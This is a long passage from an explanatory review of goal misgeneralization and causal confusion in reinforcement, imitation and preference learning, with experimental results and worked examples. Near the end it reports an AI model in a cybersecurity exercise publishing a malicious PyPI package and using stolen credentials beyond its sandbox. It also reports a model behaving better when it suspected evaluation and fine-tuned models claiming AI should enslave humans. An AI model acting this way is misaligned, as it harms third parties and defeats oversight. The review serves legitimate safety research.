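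GPT-4 could solve only 10 percent of the mazes, but it judged correctly 77 percent of the time whether a given route reached the cheese. This is encouraging for using AI systems to supervise others, and current models would probably do much better at both tasks. The experiment provides less evidence about discovering causal structure, because the prompt had already named the cheese as the goal. GPT-4 also suggested other possible weaknesses, and in one published answer it listed the location of the cheese second out of eight. The researchers, who knew which weakness they had built in, acted on that one.

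### Training where the agent does worst

Minimax regret training tries to increase *p*, the share of levels in which the two goals lead to different actions. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible expected reward and the reward it can expect from its current policy. For a policy π in level θ,

regret(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected reward and π′ ranges over all policies. A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for levels where the regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels.

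Suppose the agent always runs to the corner. Levels with cheese in the corner produce no regret, so the adversary picks levels with cheese elsewhere. If it picks only those, *p* rises from 0.02 to 1, and with *m* = 0.5 the return gap rises from 0.01 to 0.5, so the agent loses half the available reward.

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and on average over any mixture of levels it might meet in deployment. Maximizing the worst-case reward would not give this guarantee. An adversary that looked for low rewards could choose levels where even the best agent does badly, which would teach the agent little about its goal.

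The researchers tested several adversaries, with as few as one separating level in 100,000. The most advanced adversary kept a collection of high-regret levels, made small edits to them, and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It avoided most of the problem in all three games, even when separating levels were extremely rare.

Researchers can calculate the best possible reward exactly in a small maze, but rarely elsewhere. A more realistic version of the method estimated it from the agent's highest score so far in each level. With this estimate, the most advanced adversary performed worse than ordinary training in the keys game. The agent seldom earned a high score by chance in the levels that mattered, those with few chests, so the estimates were too low and the adversary overlooked those levels.

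This remedy comes closest, among those tested on these games, to finding the cause by experiment. Moving the cheese while leaving the maze unchanged is an intervention, and nobody has to tell the agent which feature matters. But the designers must provide a simulator that can produce levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy, and a reward that is correct in those levels. The method fails if training includes no such levels and the adversary's edits can't create any. For Alice's assistant, the designers would have to simulate something like a pandemic and know how much Alice would enjoy each kind of evening during it.

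### Giving the policy only causal features

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with new experiments, includes the most direct test of causal features in an agent. The agent must balance a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for every step until the pole falls, up to 500. Four inputs describe the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. The researchers added eight inputs that indicated the best action during training but became random noise in the test. One agent received all 12 inputs, and the other received only the four physical ones.

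| Version of the task | Inputs | Score in training conditions | Score with the extra inputs as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | Causal only | 500 | 500 |
| Standard pole | All | 416 | 15 |
| Long pole | Causal only | 487 | 487 |
| Long pole | All | 460 | 23 |
| Heavy pole | Causal only | 346 | 347 |
| Heavy pole | All | 490 | 14 |

The causal agents lost almost no performance in the test, which the researchers describe as closing 99.8 to 100 percent of the gap. This result was close to guaranteed because the test changed only the eight extra inputs. The causal agents never received those inputs, so for them the test was the same as training.

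The scores in training conditions are more informative. With the standard and long poles, ignoring the correlates did not lower the score and seems to have raised it. With the heavy pole, ignoring them reduced the score from 490 to 346. If the extra inputs turned to noise in a share *q* of situations, the average score of the agent with all inputs would be 490 − 476*q*, which falls below 346 once *q* exceeds about 30 percent. As with predictors, whether a correlate is worth ignoring depends on how often it fails.

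These failures also differ in kind from those in the coin game. An agent that scores 15 drops the pole almost immediately and isn't competently pursuing another goal, so this is a capability failure by Shah and colleagues' definition. The experiment shows that an agent can fail badly by depending on a correlate, but it provides little evidence about whether restricting an agent's inputs would give it a better goal.

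The idea is also hard to apply to the coin game, where the agent sees only pixels. A designer would first have to identify the coin in the image, and hiding the end wall might not stop an actor that has learned to move right. The result on the pole task applies best to agents whose inputs are already separate, meaningful variables and whose designers know which of those variables will fail.

### When the agent must find the structure itself

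In these remedies, the researchers supplied much of the answer, either by naming the right goal or features or by providing situations where the correlation no longer held. Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of what happens when a learner has to work out for itself what matters, and their results are mixed.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to answer factual questions, for which web search is useful, and maths questions, for which running code is useful. The agents earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In some training runs, every factual question carried an irrelevant cue, such as a label that looked like it came from a web index. The questions themselves always showed which tool was appropriate, so an agent could have ignored the cue.

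When the researchers added the web label to school maths problems, one agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent without the label. An agent trained without the cue searched on 1.5 percent of the same labelled problems. The extra searches were mostly harmless, since accuracy was 83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without it. Measured as a return gap, *m* is therefore only about 0.014. Even if half the training questions had been maths problems with the label, relying on the label would have reduced the agent's reward by less than 1 percent of the total available.

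The agents formed this association only with a tool they had learned to use well. During training, their accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent, while their accuracy on maths barely changed. Adding programming cues to the maths questions led to few unnecessary uses of code. Yang and colleagues conclude that greater competence may make agents more susceptible to such shortcuts. However, they compared only two tasks, and the meaning of the cue also mattered, since programming cues added to factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

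Penalizing unnecessary tool calls almost eliminated the problem without reducing accuracy. A separate language model judged whether each call was needed, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. This solution is practical, but the judge's instructions already specified that tool calls should be judged by need, so the agent again did not have to discover this from the reward for correct answers.

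*Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect in language models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers. In one group, a measure of reliance on irrelevant features fell from 39 percent to around 17 percent over 2,000 training steps, while the models' reasoning came closer to the intended causal structure. The two findings may be compatible, because training should weaken reliance on a cue that leads to wrong answers, but probably not on one that is harmless or useful throughout training.

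Finding the right causal structure may not be enough either. In the coloured digits test, which involves a predictor and not an agent, Behnam and Wang's method found the correct structure in 92 percent of runs, but its accuracy was below 50 percent when the colours were reversed.

The clearest null result comes from Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. They trained world models, which predict what will happen after each action, on recordings of several agents coordinating in simple environments. Such recordings can be misleading. If cars always move off when the light turns green, for instance, a model might learn that one car's movement causes the next car to move. The researchers reduced this problem by mixing random actions into the demonstrations:

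recorded behaviour = (1 − σ) × expert's behaviour + σ × random behaviour.

A larger σ means a stronger intervention, because more of the actions are independent of the expert's hidden intentions. Only some models used a causal graph, which an algorithm had inferred from the data, to limit which variables could influence which predictions.

Increasing σ made the graphs more accurate and improved predictions when the agents behaved in new ways, reducing errors by up to a factor of 100 when they behaved adversarially. This was the only reason that, across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs made better predictions. Among models trained with the same σ, the accuracy of the graph made no difference, and models without a graph did just as well.

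The graph helped in only two cases: when the agents could see just part of their surroundings and when the layout of the environment changed. In one test that combined both conditions, the model with the graph had 16 percent lower error than a standard model in entirely new situations and 51 percent lower error in familiar ones. However, an incorrect graph was worse than no graph.

These models predict events and do not choose goals, so the result bears most directly on capability. Still, experience in which the correlation breaks made the difference, as it did in the coin and cheese experiments. When developers can produce such experience with a correct reward, the evidence for doing so is stronger than the evidence for building an explicit causal model. When they can't, an explicit model might add more, but experiments in which an agent had to find the causal structure itself have not yet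 shown that doing so protects its goal.

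## Causal confusion in imitation and preference learning

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model on recordings of an expert to predict what the expert will do next. The trained model, or policy, then performs the task itself. An extra input can make the policy better at predicting the expert but much worse at the task. These results look like the opposite of those on tabular data, where an extra input almost never made predictions in a new domain worse.

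The recordings contain no reward, so the system has to pick up any goal from the expert's behaviour. A language model does the same on a far larger scale when it learns to continue human text.

### A driver who usually repeats the last action

Suppose a driver chooses between braking and accelerating every half second, does each about half the time, and repeats the previous action 95 percent of the time. A policy that copies the driver's previous action scores 95 percent on new recordings, because it is wrong only when the driver switches. When the policy drives, however, it copies its own previous action, so a car stopped with the brake on will never start.

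Giving the policy a camera may not help. Suppose the image indicates the right action 90 percent of the time, with errors independent of everything else. The table shows how often each policy does what the driver would do.

| Policy | On new recordings | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the camera only | 90% | 90% |
| Repeats the previous action | 95% | 50% |
| Most accurate use of both inputs | 95% | 50% |

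The third policy behaves exactly like the second. When the last action was braking and the image suggests accelerating, either the driver is still braking and the image is misleading (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095), or the driver has switched and the image is right (0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045). Braking therefore has a probability of 68 percent, so a policy that always picks the more likely action keeps braking. Adding the previous action to the camera input raises accuracy on recordings from 90 to 95 percent but leaves the car stuck.

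When the car is stuck, the same two inputs relate differently to the correct action. The car stays stopped through green lights as well as red ones, so when the image suggests accelerating, accelerating is now correct 90 percent of the time. The policy's own behaviour has caused a concept shift in the variables it can observe.

### Searching for the right causal graph

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the camera also shows the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can learn to brake only when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

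They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but it needed more human interventions (2.9 versus 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in collisions is less certain.

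De Haan and colleagues studied the problem under controlled conditions by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. These included driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper) and playing Pong. In the video games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well as the others or never did.

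Their remedy treats each input as either a cause of the expert's action or not. With *n* inputs, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible causal graphs, which means eight for MountainCar and about a billion for Pong, where a separate network had compressed the screen into 30 variables. Training a policy for every graph would be impractical, so they trained a single network that covers them all:

π<sub>G</sub>(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

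G is a list of ones and zeros, and multiplying it by the inputs X hides every input marked zero. The network is trained with randomly chosen lists, so it learns to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs.

The recordings can't show which subset of inputs is right, so the next step is to experiment. In one version, the policy runs with different subsets, and a regression estimates how much each input adds to the total reward for an episode. The regression needs one weight per input instead of one score per graph. In the other version, the algorithm finds situations where the subsets lead to very different actions, and the expert says what to do there.

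Both versions identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper. Using rewards, the policy took a few dozen episodes to perform nearly as well as one that had never seen the previous action. Asking the expert was also efficient in these two tasks. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the policy has reached, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do as well. In the video games, rewards helped but expert queries did not. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number.

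De Haan and colleagues also checked whether passive causal discovery could have found the causes in MountainCar. They measured how much information each input gives about the expert's action, both on its own and given the previous state and action.

| Input | Information alone | Information given the previous state and action |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
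| Added correlate | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

A standard discovery algorithm would treat an input as a cause only if the last column showed that it still provided information. None of the inputs provides much, and the correlate provides the most. The test fails because the car's state follows exactly from its previous state and the previous action, so even a true cause adds almost no new information. Such predictable changes are common in imitation tasks.

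The experiments therefore support the identification premise only when someone supplies a reward or answers questions. A reward also contains information about the intended goal, which a system learning a goal from demonstrations alone would lack.

### Copycat policies and their remedies

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues showed that the correlate doesn't have to be added on purpose. They gave policies the current and previous positions of a simulated robot's joints, but not its velocities. A policy needs both to tell how fast the robot is moving, but can also use them to infer the expert's last action.

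In all six tasks, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict from their own past actions than the expert's were. The prediction error was about eight times smaller for Hopper and 38 times smaller for a humanoid robot. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cloned policies for a running robot never got it moving.

Wen and colleagues reduced the problem with an adversary, a second network trained to reconstruct the previous action from the policy's internal summary of the two frames. Training penalises the summary when the adversary succeeds. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove useful information, since the previous and current actions are usually similar. They therefore gave the adversary the correct current action, so that the penalty applies only to information about the previous action that the current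 action doesn't already provide. They also limited how much information the summary can hold.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

In Hopper, a version with only the adversary was more than ten times worse than ordinary cloning at predicting the expert's actions, but it earned 683 points instead of 293. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on new recordings would pick the one that earned fewer points. Still, the second frame improved ordinary cloning in five of the six tasks, so even an input that reveals the previous action can help.

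The adversary works only if the designers already know which correlate to remove. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) instead used human attention as a guide. They recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games. They then penalised the network both for wrong actions and when the parts of the image that activated it most differed from the parts the player had looked at. The policy needs the gaze recordings only during training.

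They compared this with OREO and GMD. OREO groups pixels into objects and randomly hides whole objects during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. GMD uses gaze to choose which of the network's activations to drop at random. The table gives the average improvement over ordinary cloning on the same version of the games.

| Method | Needs gaze data | Ordinary games | Games that display the previous action |
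|---|---|---|---|
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | Yes | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Gaze helped most when the screen displayed the misleading number, as expected if players ignore that number, but it did not remove the problem. In the game Q*bert, displaying the previous action cut ordinary cloning's score from 8,646 to 3,597. GABRIL raised it to 5,840, recovering less than half of the loss. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on unfamiliar ones.

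The method assumes that misleading features do not attract the expert's gaze, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes get distracted. They did not design it for copycat problems that arise from a history of observations, where the misleading information is spread over several frames, so the expert has no single place to look away from.

### A rival diagnosis

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that these failures come from covariate shift driven by feedback, in which each mistake makes the next one more likely, and are not really about causality. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy could observe everything that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden confounder. Ordinary cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent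 that policy.

An existing result shows how serious this can be. If a policy disagrees with the expert at a rate ε and the task lasts *T* steps, the total number of errors can grow like *T*²ε, but it need only grow like *T*ε if the expert corrects the policy in the situations it reaches. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that means up to 10 errors instead of 0.1.

What the developer needs then depends on why the policy is imperfect. The invented driver can illustrate the three cases that Spencer and colleagues distinguish:

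- If the camera always shows the right action, more recordings are enough. They will include many moments when the light has just changed, and the policy can learn to follow the light.
- If the camera is right only 90 percent of the time, more recordings won't help, but a simulator can. The stuck car spends half its time stopped when it should go, whereas the driver is in that position in only 2.5 percent of the recordings. Giving those recordings 20 times as much weight makes following the camera the best policy. The simulator has to know the true state of the light, but it doesn't need a reward.
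- If the recordings contain no example of a driver starting from a stop, there is nothing to reweight, and an expert has to show the car what to do.

The two diagnoses therefore make different predictions about what will help.

| | Causal confusion | Covariate shift from feedback |
|---|---|---|
| More recordings | Unreliable while the correlate is among the inputs | Enough if the policy can match the expert |
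| A simulator | Helps if it provides a reward for comparing causal graphs | Enough without a reward if the expert visited every situation the policy will reach |
| Online expert labels | A few can identify the causes | Necessary if the recordings omit situations the policy will reach |

Spencer and colleagues have some evidence for their view. On most of seven standard control tasks, ordinary cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the expert. In Hopper, for instance, it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report that it did reasonably well with better optimization and different models. But these tasks were too easy to provide much evidence that the proposed reweighting works. Spencer and colleagues also concede that if the expert responds to something the policy can't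 observe, cloning can fail even with unlimited data.

The two diagnoses are compatible. In the driver example, feedback gets the car stuck and dependence on the previous action keeps it there. The disagreement is mainly about remedies, and the best remedy probably differs from task to task.

Cloning also shows a limit of the argument for using all features under covariate shift. The argument requires the predictor to be as good as possible on every input, but a cloned policy is good only on average, and its own mistakes can lead it to the rare inputs where it performs worst.

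### Robots that take language instructions

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) describes the problem as still unsolved for modern robots. Large robot models now produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. The paper cites research in which such models tied their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignored the instruction, or behaved much the same when the wording changed. Asking an expert while the robot is running is expensive, and the other fixes so far each address only one form of the problem.

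For goal misgeneralization, a robot that ignores its instruction is more worrying than one that fails to start. If a certain kitchen always appeared in training with the instruction to put away the bowl, the robot could learn to put away the bowl whenever it saw that kitchen. It would then skilfully put away the bowl even when someone had asked for the mug.

Guo and colleagues deal with a narrower case. A human operator watches a robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and a small network learns a correction to add to the action of the large model, which itself stays fixed. The training target is

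correction = operator's action − large model's action.

If the small network sees the large model's action, it can cancel that action exactly. Its task then provably becomes equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, which a small network with few examples can't do well. The network was therefore shown only the size of the movement, not the action itself.

In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded 57.5 percent of the time alone, 95 percent with the correction, and 40 percent when the small network also received the large model's action as input. On a real robot plugging in connectors, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10 to 53 percent, with ten attempts per type of plug. Retraining the large model on the same corrections gave a success rate of only 20 percent.

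Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, but their theorem shows only that the extra input makes the right answer harder to learn, not impossible. That fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and limited models. The pad's average overlap with the target was actually higher with the extra input, at 51 percent compared with 39 percent for the large model alone. Still, this is a recent, practical case in which removing an input more than doubled the success rate.

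### Goals learned from comparisons

Most of these failures are failures of capability. Confusion about the goal itself, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls reward confusion, is easiest to see when an agent learns its goal from people's judgments. A person compares two attempts at a task, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. A common formula for the probability that the person prefers attempt B to attempt A is

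P(B preferred) = e<sup>r(B)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>),

where r is the total reward of an attempt. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to earn as much of the learned reward as possible.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated robots. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, which let them check both the reward model and the resulting behaviour. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons.

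| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked, since in every task the learned reward was higher for the bad behaviour than for the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward. The reaching robot, for example, folded its arm and spun very fast because high speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data.

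In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards towards the head, but the true reward depended on the spoon's distance from the mouth in either direction. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

A simplified version shows how such a reward can be so accurate. Let *x* be the spoon's position on a line, with the mouth at 0 and positions behind it positive. The true reward is −|*x*| and the learned reward is *x*. The two rank any pair of positions in front of the mouth identically. If a share *q* of the positions lies behind the mouth, at similar distances to those in front, the learned reward ranks a pair wrongly with probability

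*q*² + ½ × 2*q*(1 − *q*) = *q*.

With 2.4 percent of positions behind the mouth, the learned reward would therefore be correct on 97.6 percent of comparisons, and an agent maximizing it would move the spoon as far back as the arm could reach. Average accuracy is a poor guide here because the agent seeks out the positions with the highest learned reward, which are the ones where the reward is wrong.

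The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal feature, so the separation premise does not hold in its simple form. When Tien and colleagues removed the non-causal inputs, the reaching robot improved greatly, but the feeding robot did not. The keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze were similar in that they contributed to the reward but the agent overvalued them.

Hiding a cause from the reward model did even more harm. When the reward model could not observe the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the goal but not to carry it out.

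Several obvious remedies did little. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in the feeding task from 6 to 60 percent, but success at scratching stayed near zero. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the situations the agent reached. Penalizing the agent for leaving the training data made matters worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons of the agent's own behaviour over 50 rounds, and the agent still performed poorly. This last result fits poorly with both diagnoses of imitation failures, since labels on the situations a policy reaches should have helped. But the test was preliminary and added only ten attempts per round.

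The results were better for a simulated running robot whose reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With enough comparisons, the reward model's preference for the bad behaviour became small or disappeared. For the scratching robot, adding an input that recorded successful scratches greatly improved performance. Both results suggest that a goal is easier to learn when one of the inputs directly represents it, which will rarely be true of human values.

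### What comparisons can identify

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) studies the same problem in the reward models that developers use to train language models. It borrows assumptions from causal inference that a reward model needs to generalize reliably to new prompts and answers, and contrasts them with how developers usually collect data.

One such requirement, overlap, is that the features which might matter must vary separately. Suppose people judge answers by accuracy and length, so that the difference in reward between two answers is

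*w*<sub>1</sub> × (difference in accuracy) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (difference in length).

If the more accurate answer is always longer by the same amount, the comparisons determine only the sum *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>. A reward model that rewards only length then fits as well as one that rewards only accuracy, however many comparisons there are. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's tests include training data with correlated factors of this kind.

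Another requirement is that nothing hidden influences both the prompt and the judgment. The paper singles out confounding by users' characteristics. For example, if anxious people ask most of the medical questions and also prefer cautious answers, a reward model may learn that medical answers should be cautious, when the preference actually came from who was asking. A doctor using the same system would then get unhelpfully cautious answers.

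They recommend targeted interventions in data collection. A developer could pad an accurate answer with irrelevant sentences and ask people to compare the two versions, or show the same medical answer to many kinds of users. Under the earlier proposal for a causal model of human preferences, the system would request such cases itself. Neither approach helps with features that both the developer and the system fail to vary.

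### When extra inputs are safe

Causes are hard to find in passive data in imitation learning, as they were in the tabular tests. Discovery algorithms usually identified no causes in the tabular tests, and a test of the same kind would have missed both causes in MountainCar. The successful searches for causes in imitation used rewards or expert answers. Remedies that skipped the search needed prior knowledge of the correlate or data on people's gaze.

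Extra inputs that are safe in a risk predictor can be unsafe in a reward model or an imitation policy. No one tries to maximize a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, but an agent trained on a learned reward is pushed toward inputs on which that reward is too high. A driving policy also changes its own future inputs. In either case, a correlate that improves average accuracy can determine what the system does.

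Leaving inputs out can still do harm. Hiding the food ruined the feeding robot's goal, and most of the simulated robots did worse with one frame than with two. Removing the earlier frame from a driving policy's input stops the policy from copying its last action, but also leaves it unable to measure how fast the car in front is moving.

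## Large pretrained models under extreme shift

A designer can hide the previous action from a driving policy because that action is a separate input. A large language model instead receives text, in which causes, effects and coincidences appear side by side, and the role of a word depends on the question. Hypertension is an effect when the model estimates someone's risk of diabetes, but a cause when it estimates their risk of a stroke. The model also forms its own internal features during pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text or other data.

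The choice between causal features and all features therefore has no direct equivalent here. The closest question is which of a model's learned concepts will govern its behaviour when they no longer lead to the same action.

### Working out which domain it is in

Pretraining data come from an enormous number of domains, usually without domain labels. A model can often infer the domain from the surrounding text and adjust its prediction. The ideal prediction is a weighted average over the possible domains, and the context changes the weights, as with the hidden weather in the ice cream example.

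Suppose a model has learned both towns' habits but has not been told which town it is in. If people bought ice cream on eight of the last ten days, the odds are about 39 to 1 that this is the sunny town. The model's estimate for a day with shorts then rises from the pooled 77 percent to 86 percent, which is correct for that town. Gupta and colleagues' network similarly recognized handwriting more accurately after receiving other images by the same writer.

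With this kind of inference, correlates do much less harm to ordinary predictions, because the model can learn where each one holds. The seller still can't use it to find out whether giving away shorts would work. And the average covers only domains the model has learned, so in a new situation the model may predict as if it were in the nearest familiar domain.

Models also reason about their own training and testing. OpenAI found that, during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. Upstox reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being evaluated and generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected it was.

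### What makes a shift extreme

A shift is extreme in the sense that matters for goals when it gives a model something new to do, not just unfamiliar data. A model that works alone for many hours can reach situations that nobody planned, and with new tools its mistakes can become actions rather than just text. By contrast, a request in a rare dialect may be unlike anything in training, but the right response is still an ordinary answer.

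Anthropic described such a case in September 2026. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. The model found a disposable email provider, registered an account with PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

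This was one of four incidents, which together involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. Many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so the count doesn't give a useful failure rate, but it shows how little such behaviour would affect an average.

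### What diverse training contributes

The best-known evidence that diversity helps comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the internet. CLIP was much more robust than earlier image classifiers to changes in the style or setting of test images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared five possible explanations, including the amount of data, the use of captions and the training objective. It found that the diversity of the training data was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

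Diverse images might help by teaching a model what a dog is, so that it recognises dogs in any style, or they might help only because they include the test styles. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated photographs from drawings and other renditions in a large web dataset and trained CLIP models on each. They found that examples from the test domain explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. Broad training therefore seems to work partly by making fewer situations new, which is useful in practice but offers less protection in situations nobody has recorded.

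*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the optimists a stronger case. Its agents learned purely by imitation, from recordings of an expert that first experimented to find out what affected what and then used the results to reach a goal. In tests, the agents discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. They had learned a procedure for finding causes, which remained useful when the causes changed.

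This weakens the claim that a model trained on fixed data can't learn to reason about interventions. However, the agents had to be able to experiment during the test, and they already had a goal. For an assistant like Alice's, the equivalent experiment would be to ask her what she wants. Whether it asks depends on the goals it learned in training, and in some situations an experiment could itself do the damage.

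### Can further training override a correlate?

Kirk and Krueger, who warned of causal confusion in 2022, thought the most important open question was whether fine-tuning can correct a model's reliance on misleading correlations. Experiments on smaller networks suggest that it often can if the network has already learned the intended feature.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used images of land birds and water birds on backgrounds that usually matched the type of bird. An ordinary network was only about 75 percent accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. The researchers kept the network's internal features and retrained only the last layer, which combines those features into an answer, on data with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to about 93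 percent. The original network could already recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

This remedy requires someone to know that backgrounds are the problem. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, try to do without that knowledge. Their method, MARLA, sets aside 20 percent of the training data and records the probability *p* that the trained model gives to the correct answer for each example. It weights the examples in proportion to

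e<sup>γ(1 − *p*)</sup>,

so the ones the model handles badly count most. With γ = 5, for instance, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. MARLA then finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the model's answers along those directions only.

Without any group labels, MARLA had the best accuracy on the worst-served group in five of seven datasets and came within 0.9 percentage points of the best in the other two. It raised that accuracy from 72.1 to 78.2 percent on intensive care records, but by only 0.9 points, from 93.3 percent, on records of heart patients. IRM did worse than ordinary training on the heart records, at 89.9 percent.

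Gourabathina and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that protect only the groups developers have listed. In any population with several groups, there is at least one whose omission from the list has one of two results. Either ordinary training already protects the remaining groups as well as possible, so the special method gains nothing, or some solution that best protects them serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training does.

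MARLA needs no list, but it still learns from mistakes. If every water bird in the data were on water, a network that followed the background would make no mistakes for MARLA to learn from. Retraining the last layer has the same limit. Both methods can correct a network's reliance on a correlate that sometimes fails in the available data, but a correlate may first fail under an extreme shift.

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, propose a method for cases where the data contain no such failures. They look for directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and a person or another model decides which ones shouldn't influence the result. During fine-tuning, they remove each unwanted direction *v* from the activity *h*:

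*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, where *v* has length 1.

The model then has to learn the new task without using that concept. One of their tests used an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), in which training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing the unwanted concepts made these answers about ten times rarer, without changing the training data or reducing performance on the coding task.

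This is the closest thing in language models to leaving out an input. Like Wen and colleagues' remedy for copycat policies, it depends on someone knowing what to remove, although here the model's activity provides clues. A concept that nobody recognises, or that the model needs for the intended task, would be much harder to deal with.

Developers of the largest models sometimes undo the training that taught a model a correlate instead of trying to train the correlate away. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that learned during training to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks whose instructions mentioned one, then began doing so in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model had learned the habit, and changed the tasks. This works when someone notices the habit early.

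### When training leaves the goal open

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the resulting model did not become broadly misaligned.

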